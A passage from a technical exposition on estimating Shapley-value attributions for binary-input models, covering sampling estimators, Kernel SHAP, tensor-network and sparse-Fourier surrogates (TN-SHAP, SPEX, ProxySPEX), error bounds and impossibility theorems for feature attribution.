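Sampling by size removes the variation between sizes. In the running example, the effect of $x_1$ is the number of other inputs that are on, so it is constant within each size and the error is zero. The effect of $x_2$ still varies among subsets with one member, because switching on $x_2$ changes the output when only $x_1$ is on but not when only $x_3$ is on.

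Complementary pairs give the exact answer whenever no interaction involves more than two inputs. The effect of each input is then a constant plus a separate contribution from each other input that is on. Every other input is on in exactly one member of the pair, so the average is the same for every pair. With larger interactions, the average can differ between pairs. For parity with three inputs, a subset and its complement always give the same marginal effect, so the second member of each pair adds no information, and the variance is twice that of random orders for the same amount of computation.

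### Kernel SHAP and paired sampling

Permutation sampling and the multilinear samplers estimate differences between pairs of outputs. Kernel SHAP instead uses the outputs themselves to estimate the additive fit described earlier, whose slopes are the Shapley values. The fit is exact at the baseline and the explained input, and each subset $S$ in between gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

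Kernel SHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights, and each run of the model contributes to the estimates for all the inputs.

In the running example, the two endpoints and two complementary pairs give the exact answer in six runs, compared with eight for the truth table. The model outputs 0 at (0,0,0) and 2 at (1,1,1), so the three slopes $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ must add up to 2. The model outputs 0 at both (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), where the additive function gives $\phi_1$ and $2-\phi_1$, so the best fit is $\phi_1 = 1$. It outputs 0 at (0,1,0) and 1 at (1,0,1), where the function gives $\phi_2$ and $2-\phi_2$, so the best fit is $\phi_2 = \tfrac12$. That leaves $\phi_3 = \tfrac12$.

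*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* reports that sampling subsets in such pairs made Kernel SHAP converge about ten times faster. It also reports that Kernel SHAP has a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows, and that an unbiased version had much higher variance. As with the fixed grid, accepting a little bias can reduce the total error.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) connects paired sampling to fits that include interactions as well as single inputs. It reports that these higher-degree fits estimate Shapley values more accurately than Kernel SHAP on several benchmark datasets.

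Changing the weights can also spread the samples more evenly across subset sizes. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large subsets most often. With 40 inputs, it draws one-member subsets about ten times as often as 20-member subsets. Leverage SHAP, a modification that Liu and colleagues describe as more accurate, instead weights subsets by their leverage scores, which measure how much each observation can influence a regression. In this regression, those scores make every subset size about equally likely.

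### The leverage-enhanced Owen method

Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to the diagonal integral. Their method uses 11 evenly spaced values of $t$, or 21 if there are more than 20 inputs. It calculates the derivatives at $t=0$ and $t=1$ exactly, since each is a single marginal effect. It divides about $5n$ subsets among the other points, with more near the middle, and combines the results with Simpson's rule.

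At each point, the method chooses a subset size $s$ with probability proportional to $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, whereas independent draws would mostly give subsets with about $t(n-1)$ members. It then reweights the effects to correct for the different distribution of sizes. When there are at most 100 subsets of a given size, it uses all of them.

They tested it on three datasets. For each subset of features $S$, they train a new model on those features alone and define $v(S)$ as how well it predicts, rather than using the output of a fixed network. To score a ranking, they remove the features in order of importance, retrain each time, and give a higher score if performance falls early.

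| Data and model | Score, exact Shapley | Score, sampled | Time, exact | Time, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, 15 features, trees | 0.5320 | 0.5319 | 11.6 min | 15 s |
| Concrete strength, 15 features, neural network | 0.4912 | 0.4925 | 197 min | 4.3 min |
| Income, 11 features, trees | 0.0700 | 0.0732 | 176 s | 58 s |
| Crime, 121 features, neural network | not feasible | 0.2409 | not feasible | 28 min |

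On the concrete data, the method is about 46 times faster than exact calculation. If every model takes about the same time to train, this means training roughly 700 of the 32,768 possible models. The rankings are nearly the same as the exact ones, and with trees the top seven features match. On the income data with trees, the sampled ranking scores higher than the exact one, as an approximation also did in the cohort Shapley tests. Liu and colleagues don't report how far their estimates are from the exact Shapley values or compare methods at equal numbers of evaluations. They also leave out Okhrati and Lipani's sampler.

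The method also chooses subset sizes poorly when there are many features. With 121 features and $t = 0.25$, independent draws would switch on about 30 of the other 120. The method's formula puts two thirds of the probability on the empty set and most of the rest on sets with one or two members. With about 34 subsets to allocate at this value of $t$, it uses none with more than two members, and reweighting can't make up for sizes that never appear. The estimate therefore describes what a feature adds to at most two others, when it should describe what the feature adds to about 30. Liu and colleagues note that their estimate is biased and say that they care only about the ranking. But exact calculation is impossible for the crime data, so the method matters most there, and nobody can check its ranking against the true Shapley values.

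## Fitting a compact polynomial to the model

The sampling methods make no assumptions about what the truth table contains. If the table has a simple pattern, we can learn the pattern from a small sample of the model's outputs, write it as a compact polynomial, and calculate the attributions from the polynomial without running the model again. We call the fitted polynomial a surrogate.

Suppose a model has 40 inputs and no interaction involves more than two of them. Its extension then has one constant, 40 single-input coefficients and 780 pair coefficients. Of the roughly $10^{12}$ vertices, we need the model's outputs only at the 821 with at most two inputs switched on to calculate all 821 coefficients.

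Trained networks are rarely this simple, and we don't usually know in advance which interactions matter. We can't fit all of them for long inputs, because 1,000 words have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The methods below either search for the few large coefficients or store the whole truth table in factorised form.

### Reading the attributions off the coefficients

For the monomial form with baseline $(0,\dots,0)$ and explained input $(1,\dots,1)$, the attribution to input $i$ is the sum of $a(S)/|S|$ over the sets $S$ that contain $i$, as given earlier.

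The Fourier form has a different rule. The methods for language models use the factor $1-2x_i$, which is 1 when the input is off and −1 when it is on:

$$g(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} F(S) \prod_{i \in S} (1-2x_i).$$

On the diagonal, the derivative of one term with respect to one of its inputs is $-2F(S)(1-2t)^{|S|-1}$. This integrates to $-2F(S)/|S|$ if $|S|$ is odd. If $|S|$ is even, the two halves of the path cancel and the integral is 0. So

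$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Even-sized terms drop out because the product of an even number of factors is 1 at both ends of the path, so there is no change to divide among the inputs. In the running example, the single-input coefficients are $-\tfrac12$, $-\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, and the rule gives $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The two pair terms contribute nothing, even though $x_1$ interacts with both other inputs. The single-input terms already include the credit for those interactions, because the Fourier expansion of the monomial $x_1x_2$ has a term for each input alone as well as one for the pair.

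The rule is also why it helps to sample subsets in complementary pairs. Subtracting the output at one vertex from the output at the opposite vertex cancels the even-sized terms, which could only have added noise.

Other attributions are just as easy to read off. The Banzhaf value is the gradient at the centre of the cube, where every factor $1-2x_i$ is 0, so only the single-input term contributes and the value is $-2F(\{i\})$. If the centre is the baseline, every factor starts at 0 and each term divides equally among its inputs, whether their number is odd or even. For the running example, this gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac34$, which matches the average calculated earlier over all eight baselines. With a surrogate, switching to a fractional baseline needs no more model outputs.

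### Products with other endpoints

When the inputs of a product start and end at different values, they no longer share it equally. Sun and Sundararajan give an efficient algorithm for this case. For the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ between $r$ and $s$, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$(s_i - r_i)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}\,X_k.$$

$X_k$ is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing $k$ of the other inputs. Each product contains the final values of the chosen inputs and the initial values of the rest. There are $2^{n-1}$ products across all $k$, but we don't have to calculate them separately. We start with $X_0 = 1$ and bring in the other inputs one at a time. When we bring in input $m$, each new $X_k$ equals $s_m$ times the old $X_{k-1}$ plus $r_m$ times the old $X_k$.

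In the importing firm example from earlier, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. To find the attribution of the amount, we first include the price, which gives $X_0 = 1$ and $X_1 = 12$. Including the exchange rate then gives $X_0 = 1$, $X_1 = 1.5 + 12 = 13.5$ and $X_2 = 18$. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives an attribution of $\tfrac13 + 2.25 + 6 \approx 8.6$.

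This takes about $n^2$ steps for one input of one monomial and stores only $n$ numbers. A polynomial with $N$ monomials takes about $n^2N$ steps per input. To attribute all the inputs, Gauss–Legendre quadrature is faster, because running products from the left and the right give every derivative at a node in about $n$ steps, and $n/2$ nodes are enough. Both approaches also work for Fourier terms, whose factors $1-2x_j$ have different values at the two ends.

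### The truth table as a tensor

A tensor is an array that can have more than two dimensions. With $n$ binary inputs, the truth table is a $2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2$ tensor with one dimension per input. To evaluate the extension at $z$, we multiply the tensor along each dimension by the vector $(1-z_i,\,z_i)$ and sum the results. This is the vertex formula in different notation. Replacing the vector for input $i$ with $(-1,\,1)$ gives the partial derivative with respect to $z_i$.

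A tensor network stores the table as a set of small arrays, one per input, joined by shared indices. In the simplest version, the tensor train, each input has one matrix for "off" and one for "on". To look up an output, we pick one matrix per input and multiply them in order. The running example is

$$x_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3.$$

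Every entry is linear in its own input, so substituting fractions directly gives the multilinear extension. To get the derivative with respect to $x_2$ on the diagonal, we replace the middle matrix with its derivative, $(0\;\;1)$, and set the other inputs to $t$. The result is $t$, which integrates to 1/2. The same exact quadrature as before works with more inputs, but evaluating the derivative at each point now takes a short chain of matrix products instead of an average over $2^{n-1}$ subsets.

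The bond dimension, $\chi$, is the size of the index shared by neighbouring arrays. With 40 inputs and $\chi = 8$, a tensor train has about 5,000 numbers.

We can find how large the bonds must be by splitting the inputs into two groups and writing the truth table as a matrix, with a row for each setting of one group and a column for each setting of the other. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that the rank of this matrix can't exceed the product of the dimensions of the bonds that cross the split. In the running example, splitting $\{1\}$ from $\{2,3\}$ gives rank 1 and splitting $\{1,2\}$ from $\{3\}$ gives rank 2, matching the bond sizes above. If the bonds are too small, some error remains no matter how many outputs we collect.

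Low rank is a weaker requirement than having few terms. A polynomial with $N$ terms, whether monomials or Fourier products, has rank at most $N$ across every split of the inputs, and its rank can be much smaller. With ten inputs, parity has about a thousand monomial terms but rank 2, and the model that outputs 1 only when all inputs are on has about a thousand Fourier terms but rank 1.

The order of the inputs can greatly affect the bond sizes a tensor train needs, though. For example, with ten pairs of inputs, the function $\prod_j (1 + x_jy_j)$ needs bonds of size at most 2 if each $x_j$ is next to its $y_j$. If all the $x$'s come before all the $y$'s, the middle bond must have size 1,024.

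### TN-SHAP and TN-SHAP-G

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) introduced TN-SHAP, which is designed for continuous features and uses a tree-shaped tensor network as a surrogate for the model. The surrogate is multilinear in a transformed version of each feature, and a small network learns the transformation. One surrogate, fitted with about 250 model runs, covers a group of 100 similar inputs.

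On a diabetes dataset, Heidari and colleagues compared the results with exact values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of attributions are proportional. KernelSHAP-IQ is a sampling method that fits interactions by regression.

| Method | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 runs per input | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |

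For single features, TN-SHAP took 68 milliseconds per input, including each input's share of the training time, and KernelSHAP-IQ took 635. Neither method recovered the three-way interactions. The surrogate can evidently be accurate enough for Shapley values and still get the larger interactions wrong.

Heidari and colleagues get part of their training sample by running the model with features scaled by fractions $t$. This needs care if the inputs are binary, because it would be casting, and the surrogate would learn the network's behaviour between the vertices. They also write that $n+1$ points on the diagonal determine a multilinear function, which can't be right, since the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere on the diagonal. Their algorithm doesn't depend on this claim, because it evaluates a separate difference for each feature.

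TN-SHAP-G, the later version by Heidari and Rabusseau, fits the truth table of a masked graph, so its inputs are binary. It has one array per atom and one bond index per chemical bond, which avoids choosing an order. Heidari and Rabusseau run the model on a sample of masks and adjust the arrays to minimise the squared error. The sample includes masks of all sizes, connected groups of atoms, and single atoms and pairs.

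On molecules of up to 20 atoms, where they could calculate exact values, the cosine similarity to those values was 0.993 to 0.998 for single atoms and 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs. They claim a similarity above 0.99 from as few as 50 model evaluations. But in their comparison of budgets, 50 evaluations were enough only to pass 0.95, which took 500 with permutation sampling and 5,000 with the sampling method SHAP-IQ. The results above 0.99 with a stated budget used more than 50 evaluations. They used 115 of a possible 2,048 on artificial graphs with 11 nodes, and about 480 on molecules of up to 14 atoms.

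Each molecule needs its own surrogate, and training one took about 4 seconds in their fastest setting. GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks, took about 2 seconds on the same small molecules. They argue that the surrogate saves time after five or more queries about one molecule, but the exact values don't change between queries, so we could save and reuse them. A better reason to use the surrogate is that the exact method runs out of memory on larger graphs.

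For proteins with up to 620 nodes, the method first groups the nodes into 12 to 18 regions and fits a surrogate to those regions. The surrogate explained more than 80% of the variance in the model's outputs on held-out masks. The attributions summed to the correct total within about $10^{-5}$, but nobody can check whether that total is divided correctly among the regions.

The method needs a large bond dimension when distant parts of the graph interact strongly. In a message-passing network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring atoms, and the rank across a split can be large if many short walks cross it. A graph transformer is even harder to fit because its attention connects every pair of atoms directly. On six molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau raised the bond dimension to 12 and trained for longer, but the surrogate still explained only 52% of the variance. The cosine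 similarity for single atoms was 0.915.

### Finding the large Fourier coefficients

Text has no graph to copy, and a prompt can contain hundreds of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few inputs. It scales to about 1,000 inputs, which can be words, sentences or image patches. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative as a pair.

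The search depends on choosing the masks so that the coefficients fall into groups. In the running example, we use four masks instead of eight: (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). The model's outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Averaging these outputs with different patterns of signs gives four numbers, each the sum of two Fourier coefficients. We then flip input 1 in every mask and repeat the calculation.

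| Coefficients in the group | Sum | Sum after flipping input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $F(\varnothing) = \tfrac12$ and $F(\{1,2,3\}) = 0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $F(\{1\}) = -\tfrac12$ and $F(\{2,3\}) = 0$ | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| $F(\{2\}) = -\tfrac14$ and $F(\{1,3\}) = \tfrac14$ | 0 | −1/2 |
| $F(\{3\}) = -\tfrac14$ and $F(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac14$ | 0 | −1/2 |

Flipping an input reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that input. In the second row, the sum changes sign but not size, which suggests a single large coefficient whose set contains input 1. Flipping inputs 2 and 3 would leave this sum unchanged, so the set must be $\{1\}$. In the last two rows, the sum changes size, so each of those groups contains more than one large coefficient.

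Flipping 1,000 inputs one at a time would mean repeating all the masks 1,000 times. Kang and colleagues instead flip many inputs at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code. The sign changes then work like a received message, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the set even if small coefficients in the same group have corrupted some of the signs. Correcting up to five errors takes about 50 patterns for 1,000 inputs.

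The algorithm makes three independent groupings of 256 groups each. A coefficient that shares a group in one grouping is often alone in another. Once the algorithm has decoded the coefficient there, it can subtract that coefficient from the other groupings, which may leave another coefficient alone in its group. The procedure takes about 38,000 masks for 1,000 inputs.

An earlier algorithm looked for sparse monomial coefficients, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because it amplified noise. The formula for $a(S)$ adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ outputs, so errors in the outputs accumulate. Such errors tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average.

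Kang and colleagues define a 1 as a masked input in one place and as a kept input in another. Anyone who calculates attributions from these coefficients should check which definition applies, because using the wrong one reverses the sign of every attribution.

### Using trees to find the interactions

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times to explain one output is expensive. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, get similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs by using decision trees to find the interactions:

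1. Draw masks uniformly at random, so that each input is kept with probability 1/2, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees, a sum of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees to Fourier form and keep the largest coefficients.
4. If it improves accuracy in cross-validation, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the same outputs.

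The conversion is exact. A leaf at depth $d$ corresponds to a product of $d$ factors, each $x_i$ or $1-x_i$, which expands into $2^d$ Fourier terms. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, so its expansion has at most $4^d$ coefficients.

They tested the method on four tasks:

| Data | Binary inputs | Number of inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
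| HotpotQA, questions about several articles | Sentences | 64–128 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| DROP, questions about a paragraph | Words | 256–512 | Llama 3 8B |
| MS-COCO, captioned images | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for training, so at most 16,384 for a text of 256 words. They measured faithfulness by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains, on 1,000 new masks per example. Depending on the number of training masks, the surrogate was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a sparse linear model, which has no interactions. With more masks, the surrogate kept improving after the linear model had stopped. At equal faithfulness, ProxySPEX was about three times faster overall than SPEX on the film reviews and five times faster on the images.

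The masks can also switch off parts of a network. Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and could remove more of them than with the linear model.

### From errors in the fit to errors in the attributions

If the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the model at every vertex, each Shapley value computed from it is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. This is because each marginal effect in the Shapley average is the difference between two outputs, both of which can be wrong by $\varepsilon$. The bound is tight, because the surrogate could be $\varepsilon$ too high whenever an input is on and $\varepsilon$ too low whenever it is off. For the Shapley interaction index of $k$ inputs, the bound is $2^k\varepsilon$, which is consistent with the poor results for triples.

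The difficulty is that we can't find $\varepsilon$ without visiting every vertex. What we can measure is the average error on a sample of masks, and then the choice of masks matters. Suppose the model computes

$$x_1 + x_1x_2\cdots x_{20}$$

and the surrogate is just $x_1$. They disagree at only one of about a million vertices, so $R^2$ is above 0.99999. A test on 10,000 random masks, the number Kang and colleagues use, would miss the difference 99% of the time. But that vertex is the explained input. The model's output rises by 2 from the baseline, while the surrogate's attributions add up to only 1.

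We can work out how much damage an average error can do. In the formula for $\phi_i$, the output at a vertex with $s$ inputs on has weight

$$\frac{1}{s\binom{n}{s}} \text{ if input } i \text{ is on}, \qquad -\frac{1}{(n-s)\binom{n}{s}} \text{ if it is off}.$$

Suppose we draw the test masks by choosing a size from 0 to $n$ with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the weighted sum of errors gives

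$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2(n+1)}{n}\Bigl(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n\Bigr)} \times \text{root mean squared error}.$$

The factor is 2.7 for 20 inputs and 3.2 for 100, so a small average error guarantees accurate Shapley values. If we instead draw masks uniformly from all the vertices, the same calculation gives a factor above 100 for 20 inputs and above 50,000 for 40, which makes the guarantee useless.

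ProxySPEX draws its masks uniformly. With 256 words, nearly every mask keeps between 104 and 152 of them, so the reported $R^2$ measures how well the surrogate predicts the model with about half the text missing. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every mask size, including masks that keep almost all the words or almost none, so Shapley values from such a surrogate depend on extrapolation. Banzhaf values don't have this problem, because they depend only on the single-input Fourier coefficients, and the error in each Banzhaf value is at most twice the root mean squared error over uniform masks.

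Conversely, Butler and colleagues report that using SHAP attributions to predict outputs on random masks can give a negative $R^2$, meaning the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. Shapley values are designed to divide the difference in output between two particular vertices, so a poor fit on random masks doesn't make the attributions wrong.

Heidari and Rabusseau mention a way to correct for a surrogate that doesn't fit the model perfectly. The Shapley value is linear, so the model's attributions are the surrogate's attributions plus those of the residual, which is the model minus the surrogate. We can estimate the residual's attributions by sampling new masks. The combined estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. If the surrogate is good, the residual's marginal effects are small and a few samples are enough.

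### Whether trained networks have compact extensions

The architecture of some networks guarantees that many interaction coefficients are zero. In a message-passing network with three layers, the final features of an atom depend only on atoms within three bonds of it. If the output is a sum of contributions from the atoms, an interaction coefficient can be nonzero only when all its inputs lie within three bonds of the same atom. GraphSHAP-IQ uses this to calculate exact values. In Heidari and Rabusseau's tests, a molecule with 47 atoms took 286,782 model runs instead of $2^{47}$, or about $10^{14}$. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, which was 17 atoms in that molecule.

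Language models have no such guarantee, so the evidence must come from experiments. On film reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were as faithful as the full set from the trees, although a 256-word review has $2^{256}$ possible coefficients. They also took 20 examples from each of these tasks and ran SPEX until the surrogate explained more than 90% of the variance. For the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients, they checked how often removing one input left a set that also had a large coefficient. This happened more than 80% of the time on average, and they conclude that the interactions are hierarchical, with interactions among many inputs accompanied by interactions among subsets of those inputs.

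This pattern helps the trees find interactions, but it is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. A single monomial such as $x_1x_2x_3$ has Fourier coefficients of equal size on all eight subsets of its inputs. A model whose output changes only when all three words are present would therefore get a perfect score for hierarchy, even though adding just one or two of those words to the baseline has no effect.

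Uniform masks also make extensions look simpler than they are. If the output depends on ten particular words all being present, only about one mask in 1,000 shows the effect, so a surrogate can ignore it and still have a high $R^2$. These experiments are good evidence that language models behave simply on half-masked text, but they don't rule out large interactions that matter when few words are masked.

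The choice of replacement values changes the result too. Heidari and Rabusseau fitted surrogates to 30 molecules of up to 20 atoms with each of three replacements for the features of a masked atom:

| Replacement | $R^2$ on held-out masks | Similarity, single atoms | Similarity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average features | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| All zeros | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| All ones | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |

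Replacing features with ones gave the highest $R^2$ but the worst pair interactions. The outputs varied about 30 times as much this way, so the surrogate could explain most of the variance through the effects of single atoms and still get the interactions wrong. In a separate test on 15 molecules, deleting masked atoms instead of overwriting their features lowered the similarity for pairs from 0.991 to 0.886, even with larger bonds. Deletion changes which atoms can exchange messages, which makes the function harder to fit.

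The choice of masks affects larger interactions most. For groups of three atoms bonded in a triangle, the similarity was 0.48 when the training sample contained no masks chosen to test triangles. Adding masks that differ only in the atoms of one triangle raised it to 0.91, although the sample also grew from about 156 masks to 282.

The number of terms the polynomial needs also depends on which output is fitted. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. The extension of the total score, or logit, has one coefficient per word plus a constant. The extension of the probability, computed from the same network and masks, can have a nonzero coefficient for every subset of the words. Butler and colleagues use the logit for film reviews, which probably makes the fit easier, but the attributions then divide a difference in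 logits rather than in probability.

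## What the attributions say about the model's behaviour on binary inputs

Shapley values of the multilinear extension, when computed without sampling or surrogate error, add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the explained input. They are 0 for any input variable that never changes the output at any vertex. Two networks with the same outputs on all binary inputs get the same values, even if they differ at fractional inputs.

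An input with an attribution of 0 can still affect the output. With two inputs, the attribution of $x_1$ is the average of its effect when $x_2$ is off and its effect when $x_2$ is on. If these effects are 1 and −1, the attribution is 0, although switching $x_1$ always changes the output. The attribution can also have the opposite sign to the input's effect at a particular point. If the effects are 3 and −1, the attribution is 1, but switching $x_1$ off at (1,1) raises the output by 1.

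Neither mistake is possible if switching on the input never lowers the output. Every marginal effect has a positive weight in the Shapley formula, so if none is negative, an attribution of 0 means they are all 0. But few networks are guaranteed to have this property, and confirming it can require computing the whole truth table.

### Truth tables that share one attribution

An attribution reduces $2^n$ outputs to $n$ numbers, so many truth tables must share each one. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ both give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ between (0,0) and (1,1). Both belong to the family

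$$\tfrac12(1-c)(x_1+x_2) + c\,x_1x_2.$$

Every function in the family is 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), and gives each input an attribution of 1/2. When only one input is on, the output is $(1-c)/2$, which can be any number.

| $c$ | Function | Output with one input on | Drop when $x_1$ switches off at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
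| −3 | $2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2$ | 2 | −1 |

In the last row, each input gets half the credit for an output of 1, although the output would be 2 if either input were off.

The truth tables on $n$ binary inputs form a space of dimension $2^n$, and the attributions are linear functions of the table. Every list of $n$ attributions is possible, because an additive function can have any slopes. The truth tables with a given list of attributions therefore form an affine subspace of dimension $2^n - n$. The dimension is 5 for three inputs and 1,048,556 for 20. Knowing the output at the baseline removes only one more dimension, and completeness then fixes the output at the explained input. Pair indices recover some of the lost information, but recovering all of it takes as many numbers as the truth table has entries.

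The interaction coefficients measure how far an attribution can be from the effect of removing one input. Write $d_i$ for the drop in output when input $i$ alone switches off at $(1,\dots,1)$. Every monomial that contains $i$ disappears, so $d_i$ is the sum of their full coefficients, while $\phi_i$ contains only a share of each. The gap is

$$d_i - \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i}\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\Bigr)a(S).$$

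In the running example, both pair coefficients for $x_1$ are 1, so the gap is 1, and removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 rather than by its attribution of 1. An attribution is close to the effect of removing that input alone only if the interactions are small or cancel.

### When the ranking isn't the best order

Perhaps the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Insertion tests reward an early rise in output, so we might expect exact Shapley values to give the best order. Hama and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three inputs. Starting from an output of 0, we can write it as

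$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + A\,x_1x_2.$$

The two inputs in the product share $A$ equally, so the Shapley values are $3 + A/2$, $2 + A/2$ and 1. If $A$ is above −2, the ranking is $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$. But once $x_1$ is on, switching on $x_2$ adds only $2 + A$, which is less than the 1 that $x_3$ adds if $A$ is below −1. With $A = -1.5$, the outputs are:

| Order | Outputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (Shapley ranking) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
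| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |

The Shapley value ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$ because it averages over all orders, including those in which $x_2$ comes before $x_1$ and adds the full 2, while the test uses only one order. Hama and colleagues conclude that neither measure is wrong, since they weight interactions differently.

The Shapley ranking is always the best order if the model is a strictly increasing function of an additive function, as in logistic regression, loglinear models and naive Bayes. Sorting the inputs by their slopes in the additive function maximises the sum of the first $k$ slopes for every $k$, so it also maximises the model's output. The Shapley values give the same ranking because, of any two inputs, the one with the larger slope adds at least as much to any set that contains neither. The argument still works if the increasing function is flat in places, as ReLU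 is, because inputs that then tie are interchangeable. It therefore covers the single-unit networks A and B, but generally not networks with hidden layers.

Interactions also change what counts as a good score. A random order has an expected insertion score of 0 for an additive model, but $-\tfrac43$ in the running example. The Shapley ranking's score of −1 in that example is the best that any order can achieve, even though it looks poor.

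### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) considers two questions that people try to answer with attributions. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant asks whether raising a feature such as income would raise the model's output. In spurious feature identification, a developer asks whether the output responds at all to a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

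Their main theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. The linearity condition says that if a model has no interactions, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's part of the model. Both Shapley values and integrated gradients qualify. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its explained value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the question is about.
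- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks are rich enough for this.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the explained input. For example, if a model has one feature, with baseline 0 and explained value 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls to 1. The attribution is 1 for both models, although near $x = 1$ the first is rising and the second is falling.

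Any rule that uses only the attributions must produce the same result for both models. If its worst-case probability of being right is at least $p$ for rising models, it is at most $1-p$ for falling ones, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

Binary inputs don't satisfy the first assumption. The only possible change is from one value to the other, so any range that includes the change also includes the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results extend only to discrete inputs that take more than a few values. With a single binary input, the attribution $f(1) - f(0)$ is exactly the effect of switching it from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues also study models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, and show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time. On binary inputs $x^n = x$, so every such model is $(a-1)x$ and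 the sign of its attribution always matches the sign of the effect of switching the input.

With several binary inputs, however, interactions bring the problem back. The function

$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$$

has the same attributions as the running example, $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the same outputs at (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). In the running example, switching off one input at (1,1,1) lowers the output by 2, 1 or 1. Here it never changes the output.

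With three or more inputs, any attributions $\phi_i$ and any removal effects $d_i$ can occur together in some truth table. For three inputs, let $e_i = d_i - \phi_i$. We give each single input the coefficient $\phi_i - e_i$ and the pair $\{1,2\}$ the coefficient $e_1 + e_2 - e_3$, with the same pattern for the other pairs. With more inputs, single and pair terms are still enough. We therefore can't tell from the attributions alone whether switching off an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, unless we know something else about the model.

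Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 paper on cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others conclude from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure that compares death rates. The inputs are binary because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. A Shapley value near zero could also come from effects that cancel each other out.

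The remedy is to test the model directly, which is easier when the inputs are binary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether it responds to small changes in ten continuous features. Ten binary inputs have only 1,024 combinations, so we can try them all while the other inputs stay fixed and get a certain answer. Finding the effect of switching each of $n$ inputs alone takes only $n+1$ runs.

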